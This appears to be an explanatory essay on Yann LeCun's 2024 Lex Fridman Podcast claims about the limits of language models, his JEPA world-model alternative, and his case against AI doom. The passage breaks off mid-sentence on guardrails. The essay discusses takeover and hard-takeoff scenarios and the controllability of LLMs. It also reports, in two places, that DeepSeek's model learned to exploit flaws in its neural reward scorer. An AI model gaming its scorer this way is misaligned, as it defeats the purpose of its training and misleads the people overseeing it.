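# Yann LeCun on the Lex Fridman Podcast (March 2024): the limits of language models and the case against AI doom

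## What did LeCun claim in the episode?

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and underlies almost all current AI. In March 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he spent nearly three hours on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* defending two controversial opinions. He thought that the language models behind products such as ChatGPT would not reach human-level intelligence, and that people who expect AI to escape human control and kill everyone were mistaken. His argument for the second opinion relied heavily on the first.

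### The episode and its guest

The Lex Fridman Podcast (2024) released the 174-minute conversation on 7 March as episode 416. Fridman is a computer scientist who does long interviews with researchers and public figures, and this was LeCun's third appearance. Going by the outline in *#416*, they spent most of the first hour and forty minutes on how machines learn, then discussed political bias and open release, and reached AI catastrophe only after two and a quarter hours. They had in mind OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, as Llama 3 had not yet been released.

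LeCun earned his doctorate in Paris in 1987 and, after a postdoc in Toronto, joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988, according to Dartmouth's short biography, *Yann LeCun*. He is best known for his work on convolutional neural networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image and which he applied early on to reading printed and handwritten characters. He became a professor at New York University in 2003 and joined Facebook in 2013 as founding director of its AI research laboratory, FAIR. He became the company's chief AI scientist in 2018 and shared that year's Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He left Meta in late 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that builds the kind of AI he recommended to Fridman.

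At the time, LeCun's employer, Meta, had a financial interest in one of the questions discussed, whether to share AI models openly. Meta gave Llama away while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their leading models proprietary, and Fridman asked how a company could spend so much on chips and still release the model for free. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun answered that Meta earns its money from services, through advertising or fees from businesses. A pizzeria, for example, might pay for a model that takes orders over WhatsApp. He said Meta has to build the model for its own huge user base anyway, so sharing it does the company no harm, and outsiders may improve it or build applications that Meta can buy. In an earlier interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he had conceded that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent". A commenter on LessWrong, an online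 forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, more bluntly likened the situation to asking a star quarterback whether to ban football.

The suspicion is reasonable, but his opinions didn't change when he left the job. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, interviewed him the autumn after he left and found him still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He does have a new commercial interest. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* lists among its aims for the company's systems understanding the real world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning, the four abilities he told Fridman language models lack.

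### Language models, world models and weights

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A long word such as "unbelievable" might be split into three. The list of possible tokens is finite, and LeCun says this matters because it lets a network assign a probability to every possible next token.

Engineers train such a model by taking existing text, hiding part of it, and adjusting the network until it guesses the hidden part well. This is *self-supervised learning*: nobody has to label anything by hand, because the text already contains the right answers. In an *autoregressive language model* (LLM for short, since nearly all large language models are of this kind) the network may look only at the tokens to the left of the one it is guessing. For a passage of n tokens it learns the factors of a product:

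P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to choose one token at a time. Given "The cat sat on the", the model might assign a probability of 40 per cent to "mat", 15 per cent to "sofa" and the remainder to thousands of other tokens. The program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model.

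LeCun had promoted self-supervised learning for years, and he told Fridman that LLMs were an "incredibly impressive demonstration" that it works. He had expected that success to come from video. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a later published conversation, covers the decade or more he had already spent on video prediction when text models took off. He had hoped that learning to predict what happens next in a video would force a system to work out that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. He was surprised that such a simple form of prediction did so well on text, while video proved much harder.

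What he wanted from video was a *world model*. This is a model that takes an estimate of the present state of the world, s, and a possible action, a, and predicts the state that would follow:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

A machine can use such a model to plan. It runs a candidate series of actions through f, compares the predicted result with its goal, and keeps searching until it finds a series whose result is close enough. The state can leave out most details of the world. Someone planning a drive across town needs to know about the roads and traffic, but not the colour of the houses.

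LeCun said that an LLM produces one token after another without planning its answer, the way a distracted person answers an easy question. Fridman objected that a good enough predictor of tokens might contain a world model, in which case writing one token at a time would be no handicap. LeCun replied that this assumes the LLM has a world model. He thought it possible to build one by prediction, but "most probably" not by predicting words, because language carries too little information.

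A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers, produced by training, that determine how the network responds to any input. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-4 on machines it controls and lets customers send in questions. With an *open-weight model* such as Llama, anyone may download the weights, run them on their own hardware and train them further on their own data. LeCun mentioned a project in India to make Llama 2 speak the country's 22 official languages. Open weights also make it easier to use Llama in ways its makers never intended, as the writer Robert Wright pointed out in a reply to the episode, *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief* (2024). LeCun and Wright both call such models "open source".

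### The four claims

LeCun began by arguing that intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He said that LLMs have none of these or have them only "in a very primitive way". He still saw uses for LLMs and expected a whole industry to grow up around them.

LeCun argued that the better approach is to build world models, which machines would learn largely by watching video. These models should predict an abstract summary of what comes next and ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the texture of a carpet the camera has not yet reached.

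LeCun said that scenarios in which AI escapes control and kills everyone rest on assumptions that are "mostly false". The main ones are that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will arrive as a single event, and that an intelligent system will naturally want to dominate.

LeCun did take concentration of power seriously as a danger. He expected people to soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and he called control of those assistants by a few companies "a much bigger danger than everything else".

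LeCun nonetheless told Manyika that machines will at some point be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and he told Fridman that the work would take "at least a decade and probably much more". He disagrees with his opponents about how machines will get there, when, and what will happen along the way.

### How the claims depend on one another

Soon after the episode, a LessWrong member published *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, compiled from the transcript. It ends with a list of LeCun's disagreements with the forum's typical reader. The first is his belief that LLMs will not lead to superintelligence, and the member calls his longer timelines "downstream of that belief". The member wrote that LeCun's other views "start to make more sense" once a reader takes that belief into account.

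LeCun's argument is roughly that if bigger LLMs cannot produce human-level AI, researchers still have to work out how machines can learn from video, remember, and plan at several levels of detail, and how to make these parts work together. He also expects problems that nobody has met yet, so he estimates that this will take a decade or more. Because progress will be gradual, machines about as clever as a cat or a parrot should appear well before machines as clever as people. Engineers can use the weaker machines to learn which safety measures work and correct the ones that fail. On that timetable, he thinks restricting access to the models of 2024 prevents little harm and gives a few companies control over what everybody reads.

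On 30 May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Decoder noted that neither LeCun nor any leader from Meta did. When TIME asked LeCun why he disagreed with Hinton and Bengio, he said Hinton had suddenly begun to worry because he rated LLMs' intelligence more highly than LeCun did and was more optimistic that they would reach human level. LeCun added that Hinton thinks a more intelligent entity will want to take over, whereas he himself sees no connection between intelligence and wanting to rule.

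The weakest step in LeCun's reasoning is the inference that human-level AI will arrive gradually because it is far off. A field that lacks an essential idea might find it suddenly, even if that takes twenty years, and AI's abilities could then jump. LeCun answers that there is no single secret to find and that any breakthrough spreads quickly. He said other groups reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months, without detailed information about it. This is a fair reply to the fear that one laboratory will make a discovery and keep it to itself. It is a weaker reply to the fear of a *hard takeoff*, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far greater ability too fast for people to respond, perhaps because it is improving itself. The compiler of the *Highlights* post wanted more detail on why LeCun rules out a hard takeoff, and Fridman did not press him for it.

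If LLMs do reach human level, learning from video might still be the best way to build a household robot, but it would no longer be the only way to reach human-level AI. The worry about concentrated power would remain and might even grow, because the companies would control something more valuable. A bad actor could also do more harm with a free copy, so more would be at stake on both sides of the argument over open release.

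LeCun gives two arguments against an AI takeover, and only the second depends on his view of language models. The first is that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He says evolution gave that desire to social species such as baboons and wolves, but not to orangutans, which are clever and solitary. Whether or not he is right, this argument doesn't depend on how AI systems are built. The second is that engineers can keep AI under control. LeCun agrees with critics who say that LLMs are not controllable ("they're right"). He expects people to control systems of a different design, which he calls *objective-driven AI*. Such a system chooses each output by minimising a stated objective, and its designers write safety conditions, or *guardrails*, into that objective. If LLMs reached human level first, the most capable machines would be of a kind that LeCun says nobody can control.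 Of all his claims in the episode, his reassurance about safety would therefore be weakened most if he is wrong about language models.

LeCun's critics dispute different parts of his argument. Wright, who responded nine days after the episode's release, thinks LeCun measures the worth of language badly and misunderstands why people fear open models, though he grants that the case against concentrated power is "pretty strong" and calls himself an agnostic on open release. A LessWrong commenter on the episode looked up LeCun's orangutan example and found the argument "very flimsy". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, joined that discussion to clarify some of LeCun's figures, but his main criticism dates from May 2023 and concerns an earlier paper in which LeCun sketched his alternative design. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical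 alignment problem* that the design could lead to controllable AI only if somebody first solves a hard technical problem that remains open. Roman Yampolskiy, another safety researcher, was a later guest on the show, in *#431*, where Fridman gave the title of his book as *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

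## Can language models reach human-level intelligence?

LeCun begins his case against LLMs with four abilities he thinks they lack: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He told Fridman that an LLM can pass the bar exam, yet no machine can learn to drive in 20 hours like a 17-year-old, or learn to clear the dinner table in one go like a ten-year-old. He expected LLMs to improve, but gave four reasons they would not reach human-level intelligence: the data they learn from, the way their errors add up, the computation they use to answer a question, and their lack of planning.

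### Is there enough information in text?

LeCun put the training text of a large model at about 10¹³ tokens. At two bytes each, that makes 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

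LeCun rounded this to 10¹⁵, so the child has taken in about 50 times as much data as the LLM. He concluded that people get most of their knowledge from observing and handling the world, not from language.

The figure of 50 depends heavily on the speed of the optic nerve. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate of 8.75 megabits per second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes per second for both. At that rate, the child would have taken in about 6 times as much data as the language model. The ratio would be only about 2 for a newer training set of 30 trillion tokens, which the post also mentions.

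Wright objects to the whole comparison because bytes do not measure knowledge. A recording of a sentence takes far more bytes than the same sentence in print, but a listener learns no more from it than a reader does. People needed enormous amounts of sensory experience to acquire the knowledge they then condensed into a few words, so it is strange to think little of text because it is small.

Fridman made a similar point, and LeCun's answer is a better argument than the calculation. He agreed that language is compressed, but said that this makes it worse training material. Self-supervised learning predicts one part of the data from another, so it works best when the parts overlap. In a video of a rolling ball, each frame largely repeats the one before, and the small differences follow the laws of motion. A network that predicts those differences well has to learn something about how balls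 move. But writers leave out what their readers already know. Fridman thought that enough jokes about dropped cups would reveal gravity anyway. LeCun replied that most of what babies learn about objects is not in text.

This makes it plausible that text is a poor way to learn how cups fall, and Wright accepts that some things are probably better learned from video. The argument is less convincing about intelligence in general. Children born blind grow up intelligent without those 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data, though LeCun could answer that touch, by his estimate, has a similar bandwidth. People also keep most of their mathematics, law and software in writing, so the shortage he describes may hardly matter in those fields.

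### Do errors pile up?

LeCun's next argument concerns long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones, and that these errors are independent. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still right is then

P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, or one error per thousand tokens on average, the chance of an answer with no errors is 37 per cent at 1,000 tokens and under 1 per cent at 5,000. This assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun told Fridman is "a very strong assumption".

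The formula also assumes that a wrong token can never be corrected. A person who writes that 17 × 6 is 112 can check and correct it two lines later, and a language model can do the same, because it reads its earlier text before choosing each token. Suppose a model that has made an error recovers with probability r at each later token. The probability of being right then settles at r / (r + e) as the answer gets longer, instead of falling to zero. If e is 0.001 and r is 0.01, that is about 91 per cent.

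Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption that all tokens matter equally. They collect studies in which only about 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, such as a factual claim or a logical connective. Grammar and the surrounding words more or less settle the rest. They therefore split the n tokens into k key tokens and n − k others, with separate error rates:

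P(right) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Separating key tokens from the rest does not by itself improve the chance of a right answer. If all the errors in a 1,000-token answer fall on 90 key tokens, each of those must have an error rate of about 1.1 per cent to give the same total, and the chance of a right answer is still 37 per cent. The improvement depends on a further hypothesis that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, n, because even a long argument contains a limited number of crucial decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues admit that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

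*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that independence can also fail in the other direction. The researchers gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, but when they had to answer directly, even the best of the first group tested fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then planted mistakes in the record of each model's earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made, and this was true of larger models too.

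*Reasoning models*, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, did not have this problem. Those that Sinha and colleagues tested were as accurate at turn 100 after a history full of wrong answers as after a clean one. A separate test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, could not get past six without writing out its steps, while OpenAI's GPT-5, a reasoning model, managed 2,176. The test is only a rough guide to real work, because the task is artificial and a program could in theory split up the additions and do them in parallel.

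Sinha and colleagues also solve LeCun's formula for the number of steps. If a model must get every step right and has an error rate of e per step, it has a 50 per cent chance of completing ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e) steps. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1 per cent and 693 at 0.1 per cent. Even if errors compound exactly as LeCun says, engineers can enable a model to complete tasks ten times as long by cutting its error rate to a tenth.

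Results on real tasks show a similar pattern. METR, a research organisation that tests AI, compared the success of AI agents (language models that can run programs and act on the results) with the time people needed for the same tasks, mostly in software. The length of task that the best agents could complete with a 50 per cent success rate had doubled about every seven months. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a model with a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25 per cent chance at two hours. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Ord took the fit as a hint that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. However, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to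 Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that newer agents adapted to their mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat actions that had failed.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the claim that an agent's risk of failure per minute is constant. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that the risk falls as a task proceeds, for every model in the data. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that curves of success rate against task length cannot establish this. If half the tasks have a high constant risk per minute and half have a low one, success drops quickly with length among short tasks because the high-risk ones fail. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes are low-risk ones, so the curve flattens, and the risk appears to fall even though it never changes within any task.

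Zhao addressed this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, both runs succeeded more often than that. Under Zhao's assumptions, this means either that the risk rises during a task or that difficulty grows faster than the time people need. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers 10,664 runs, comes closest to LeCun's picture. Steady exponential decay best described 28 of its 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to some critical length and then failed.

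LeCun was right that errors often compound, but this doesn't set a fixed limit on the length of task an LLM can complete, because engineers can keep lowering the error rate. They can also limit the damage from outside the model. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives exponential decay for one long run under idealised assumptions, but finds that splitting the work into segments with resets keeps errors from accumulating.

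When Fridman asked whether the truth might exert a "gravitational pull" on a model, LeCun switched to another problem. He said companies can train a model on about 80 per cent of the questions most people ask, but the rest vary endlessly, and swapping a few words of a question into another language can turn a good answer into nonsense. He repeated this to Manyika in 2026. It may be a serious weakness, but it has little to do with the formula, because a model that fails on a strange question can fail in its first sentence.

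### Does a hard question get more thought?

LeCun told Fridman that he could tell LLM reasoning was primitive because the computation per token is constant. The model passes its input once through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. An answer therefore takes roughly the computation of one pass multiplied by the number of tokens, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, while people spend longer on harder problems.

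The weak point in the argument is that the number of tokens can vary. A model can write several pages of working before a one-word answer, and each token of working adds another pass through the network. Writing out the working also lets the model use earlier results in later steps. Suppose the task is to square a number, keep the last three digits, square those, and repeat this a thousand times. Each squaring needs the previous result, and a network with 90 layers has only 90 stages in a single pass. If the model writes down each result, it can read that result back in at the first layer and continue from there.

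*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proved a version of this for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, a month before the episode came out. With a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. If it can write T intermediate steps first, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) likewise describes a transformer as doing a vast amount of work in parallel but only a limited amount in series, except through the steps it writes down. LeCun was right about the limit for a model that answers immediately.

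A proof that written steps can help does not tell engineers how to make a model write useful ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one way. DeepSeek started with an ordinary autoregressive model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. Each attempt i earned a reward rᵢ, mostly for a correct final answer, and the training algorithm compared it with the rest of the group:

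Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, each right attempt gets an adjusted score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then changes the weights to make attempts with positive adjusted scores more likely. Nobody showed this first version, R1-Zero, how to reason, but during training its attempts grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

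The finished model, R1, writes few tokens for simple problems and many for complex ones, though it sometimes overthinks an easy question. This is close to what LeCun asked for in the interview, a system that "devotes more resources to complex problems than to simple problems". He added that such a system would not work by predicting tokens autoregressively, but R1, released ten months later, works that way.

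### Do language models plan what they write?

LeCun said that his mathematical thoughts are the same whether he will express them in French or English, and that people plan an answer before they put it into words. He inferred that LLMs do not plan this way because they produce text one token at a time. But a model that produces text this way might still plan the rest of a sentence inside the network.

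In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a more readable network to imitate its internal calculations. The new network's parts, called features, tend to respond to recognisable concepts, such as rabbits. The researchers traced which features activated which others, then changed the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

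In one test the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the first word of the second line, features for "rabbit" were already active, and the line ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". In another test they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and opposites were active in all three, and other features then supplied the word in the right language.

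That is very close to what LeCun said people do and LLMs don't. But the planning extends only a line of verse ahead, and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The rhyming example also can't settle LeCun's stronger claim, which was about new situations. He granted that an LLM could write out the steps of a trip from New York to Paris, but said it could do so only by reusing plans like those in its training data.

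LeCun also predicted that many systems able to plan their answers would appear "over the next few years", but that their blueprint would be "extremely different from" autoregressive LLMs. They would improve an abstract representation of the answer step by step and turn it into words only at the end. He was right about the timing, but his blueprint doesn't fit R1, which works out its answers in words, one token at a time.

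Researchers now give language models real mathematical work. Zhao's analysis of METR's data rests on a series of theorems, and Zhao reports that AI assistants, mainly Anthropic's Claude, did much of the derivation and wrote the code. DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's Codex helped review it. Zhao chose the direction of the research and checked the proofs, so the models did not do the science by themselves. But their derivation of new results is hard to reconcile with LeCun's description of LLMs as retrieving stored answers.

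### What counts as a language model?

LeCun had replied to such results by 2026, telling Manyika that there is "no search in a pure LLM". He said that systems in which an LLM produces many candidate answers and a separate network chooses the best are "no longer pure LLMs". He still considers this a very primitive kind of search, and thinks search should take place among abstract representations rather than strings of words.

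The distinction is reasonable for a system with a separate judge, but it doesn't apply to R1. DeepSeek contrasts R1 with methods that take a vote among many answers or search a tree of possible moves. R1 writes a single sequence of tokens, including its doubts and corrections, and nothing outside the model chooses the answer. R1 fits LeCun's own description of an LLM when it answers a question. The difference is in its training, which rewarded correct answers as well as predicting text.

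LeCun could say that the search moved into this training. He told Fridman that generating many attempts and keeping the best is "incredibly wasteful". He also said that engineers should use reinforcement learning, the method of trial and reward that produced R1, as little as possible. R1-Zero's training did take more than five million attempts. But a wasteful method can still work, and in the interview he said that LLMs lacked essential components, not that they were expensive to train.

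His reply therefore narrows the claim to models trained only to predict text and made to answer at once. Such a model probably won't reach human-level intelligence, and few people in the field now expect it to. But his argument about safety depends on the broader claim that the industry's current line of development, with language models at its centre, won't reach it either. He can't defend that claim by saying that each improved model is no longer an LLM, because then no result could count against it.

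The limits of the training method better support the broad claim. DeepSeek could reward R1 because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code. It found no equally reliable check for writing, and when a neural network did the scoring, the model being trained could learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. For such tasks DeepSeek relied on human examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. METR's evidence has a similar bias, since all its tasks were scored automatically, and in early 2025 its researchers noticed that agents still struggled in "messier" settings without clear feedback. Much of people's work also lacks clear feedback. A manager who reorganises a department may wait years to learn whether it was a good idea, and may never find out. If LLMs keep improving only where a program can mark the answer, LeCun will have been right about human-level intelligence,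 though mostly for a reason he did not give Fridman.

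## What did LeCun propose instead, and does it work?

During a decade of work on video prediction, LeCun tried training networks to predict the rest of a clip from its opening frames. He told Fridman that such attempts had essentially been "a complete failure", and he based his alternative on his explanation of why they failed.

### Why not predict pixels?

An LLM chooses each token from a finite list, but a list of every possible video frame would be too long to use. A small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values, and each can take 256 levels, so the number of possible pictures has more than 470,000 digits. LeCun said nobody knows how to represent a useful probability distribution over a space like that.

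Much of the detail, such as the pattern of a carpet still out of view, is also unpredictable. A network that must predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on the carpet anyway. LeCun's laboratory tried several types of network, and also trained them to fill in missing patches of still images. The same networks learned to recognise objects much better when trained on labelled pictures.

He told Manyika that scientists solve this problem by choosing what to ignore. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, predicts the pressure of a gas without using the positions of its molecules.

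LeCun's argument about probabilities proves less than it seems to, because a program can generate a convincing carpet without knowing what the real one looks like or calculating the probability of every possible carpet. Diffusion models, which LeCun described to Manyika, start from noise and remove a little at a time until a realistic picture remains. It is still unclear whether a system that draws every detail is useful for planning.

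### How does JEPA learn?

LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract representation of the missing material. Training on video goes like this:

1. Take a clip y and make a copy x with part of the picture hidden. In V-JEPA, Meta's first version for video, the hidden region stays in the same place for about 16 frames.
2. Run both through an encoder, a network that turns each into a list of numbers, its representation.
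3. Have a second network, the predictor, estimate the representation of y from that of x.
4. Adjust the networks to reduce the error:

error = ‖Pred(Enc(x)) − Enc(y)‖²

No part of the system turns the numbers back into pixels. On a windy street, the encoder can record that a tree's leaves are moving and discard the path of each leaf, because the predictor has no way to compute it.

The system can easily get a perfect score without learning anything. If the encoder gives every clip the same list of numbers, the predictor is always right. This failure is called *collapse*, and LeCun described three ways to prevent it.

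Contrastive methods also show the system pairs of different pictures and push their representations apart. LeCun published one in 1993, but he now thinks they need far too many examples, because two pictures can differ in so many ways. Distillation methods use two nearly identical encoders, train only the one that receives the damaged input, and update the other to follow it. Regularised methods include a penalty for collapse in the error.

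Randall Balestriero and LeCun published LeJEPA, a regularised method, in 2025. According to *Adaptive Latent Capacity for World Models* (2026), it projects the representations onto random directions and uses a penalty to push the results towards a bell curve. If every clip had the same representation, each projection would be a single spike, and the penalty would be large. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses this penalty to train an encoder and predictor together from scratch, without a second encoder to supply the targets.

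Meta released V-JEPA shortly before the interview. LeCun said it was his laboratory's first system to learn good representations of video, and that a simple classifier could use them to name the action in a clip fairly accurately. He also had preliminary evidence that the representations could be used to tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing.

### Can it plan?

To turn JEPA into a world model, engineers also give the predictor an action, such as turning a steering wheel ten degrees, and train it to predict the representation of what follows. A planner can then imagine H steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in:

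ŝ(t+1) = Pred(ŝ(t), a(t))

cost = ‖ŝ(H) − Enc(goal)‖²

The planner adjusts the actions to reduce the distance between the predicted result and a picture of the goal. Engineers call this model predictive control, and LeCun said they have planned rocket trajectories this way since the early 1960s. They wrote the equations for the rocket by hand, whereas a JEPA has to learn how its world behaves.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested the idea on real robots. Meta's researchers first trained the system on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained it on actions using less than 62 hours of robot recordings. According to the abstract, reprinted in the blog post *AMI not AGI?*, robot arms in two laboratories could then pick up and place objects when given a picture of the goal. The system had not been trained on data from either laboratory or for the particular task. This is good evidence that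 training on video can prepare a machine to act, though the researchers supplied the subgoals.

Planning with V-JEPA 2 was also slow, taking about 16 seconds per action according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). At that rate, a chore with 200 small movements would take nearly an hour. But a comparable planner that generated pixels took about four minutes per action, because it had to generate images of every future it evaluated.

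A comparison in *UniJEPA* (2026) shows that newer systems plan faster. The last column gives the number of settings engineers must tune in the training error.

| System | Planning success | Relative speed | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 71.2% | 8× | 6 |
| DINO-WM | 74.6% | 12× | 3 |
| LeWorldModel | 68.9% | 48× | 1 |
| UniJEPA | 75.8% | 44× | 1 |

LeWorldModel, which uses LeJEPA's penalty, is six times as fast as V-JEPA 2 and much simpler to train. But success rates have barely improved, and even the best system, the one the paper proposes, fails about a quarter of the time. *LeWAM* (2026) reduces the computation needed for planning in a different way. It trains one model both to propose actions directly and to predict their results, so the planner can start from sensible suggestions. That gives learned habits a larger role than LeCun did in the interview, where he wanted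 the system to rely mostly on planning.

### Did the generative models fail?

LeCun advised anyone interested in human-level AI to "abandon the idea of generative AI". His case on efficiency has held up well so far, but the advice was too sweeping. In the Chinese feature article *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, 蒋 (2026) describes pixel reconstruction and JEPA as the two main routes to a world model. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 (2025) learns its representations partly by reconstructing images. It then practises inside its own world model, and it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. In the interview, LeCun had praised earlier work by its lead developer, Danijar Hafner, as similar in spirit to his own.

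Dreamer 4 also predicts in a compressed space, so it supports LeCun's view that a planner shouldn't work pixel by pixel. But it counts against his stronger claim that training a network to reconstruct pictures cannot produce a useful representation. Dreamer 4's result is from Minecraft, which is simpler than a kitchen, so it doesn't show which method will suit robots better.

Generative models also have uses that JEPA lacks. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has a system called Marble that creates explorable scenes for games and film effects. JEPA can't do this because it doesn't generate images.

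Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts both camps' assumption that an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence. She told 蒋's readers that nobody knows whether it would, and that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks. The robot results don't settle the question, because they show that a learned model can guide an arm, not that it can support reasoning about law or medicine.

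### How do you plan a trip to Paris?

LeCun's favourite example of a hard planning problem is getting from his office in New York to Paris. The objective is to reduce his distance from Paris. He can divide the trip into getting to the airport and catching a plane, then divide getting to the airport into reaching the street and hailing a taxi. To reach the street, he has to stand up and take the lift. The lowest level of the hierarchy consists of muscle movements lasting milliseconds.

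Nobody could plan the whole trip as a series of muscle movements, because the calculation would be enormous and the traveller doesn't yet know how long the taxi will take to arrive. People instead make a rough plan, start to act, and fill in the details later.

Even at the upper levels, where an LLM can reuse plans from its training, it may lack an internal map. 蒋 describes a 2024 experiment with a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave reasonable routes between two places but did badly when it had to make a detour. At the lower levels, LeCun said, words are no use, because nobody can describe how to stand up from a chair in enough detail for a machine to do it.

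Engineers could already build a two-level planner by designing both levels by hand, with one program to find a path from the living room to the kitchen and another to work out how a robot dog should move its legs. LeCun said there was "zero demonstration" of a system that had learned the levels for itself. He later told Manyika that he would train the lower levels to make detailed predictions over short periods, and the higher levels to discard more detail and predict further ahead. He left open how the system should choose a level for a given problem.

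Researchers have since begun to work on hierarchical planning. *H-JEPA* (2026) aims to learn hierarchical world models end to end for visual planning, and *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* treats a whole skill as one action, so that a short plan can cover a long task. In V-JEPA 2's earlier robot tests, people did the higher-level planning.

### Can the same method answer questions?

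LeCun wanted to use this kind of search for conversation as well. He described an *energy-based model*, a network that takes a question x and a possible answer and produces a single number, E. The number is zero if the answer suits the question and large if it doesn't. The system would start with a rough representation of an answer, z, and improve it in small steps of size η:

z ← z − η × ∂E(x, z)/∂z

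Each step moves z in the direction that lowers E fastest. When E stops falling, a simple decoder turns z into French, English or any other language. A hard question can take more steps than an easy one.

JEPA is an energy-based model, with its prediction error as the energy. When it collapses, the energy is zero for everything. LeCun pointed out that LLMs avoid this automatically because their probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of the right word lowers that of the others.

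The hard part is training a network to tell good answers from bad ones. LeCun noted that AI companies already train something similar, a reward model that predicts how people will rate a chatbot's answers, but they use it to adjust the chatbot rather than to search for an answer. A system that searches directly for the lowest energy can exploit flaws in the network that scores its answers, as DeepSeek's model could in training. LeCun's design therefore needs a network that can reliably score essays and business plans, which the makers of reasoning models don't have.

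### Are guardrails enough to make it safe?

Makers of LLMs rely on training to prevent bad behaviour. In objective-driven AI, the guardrails are extra terms in the cost that the planner minimises:

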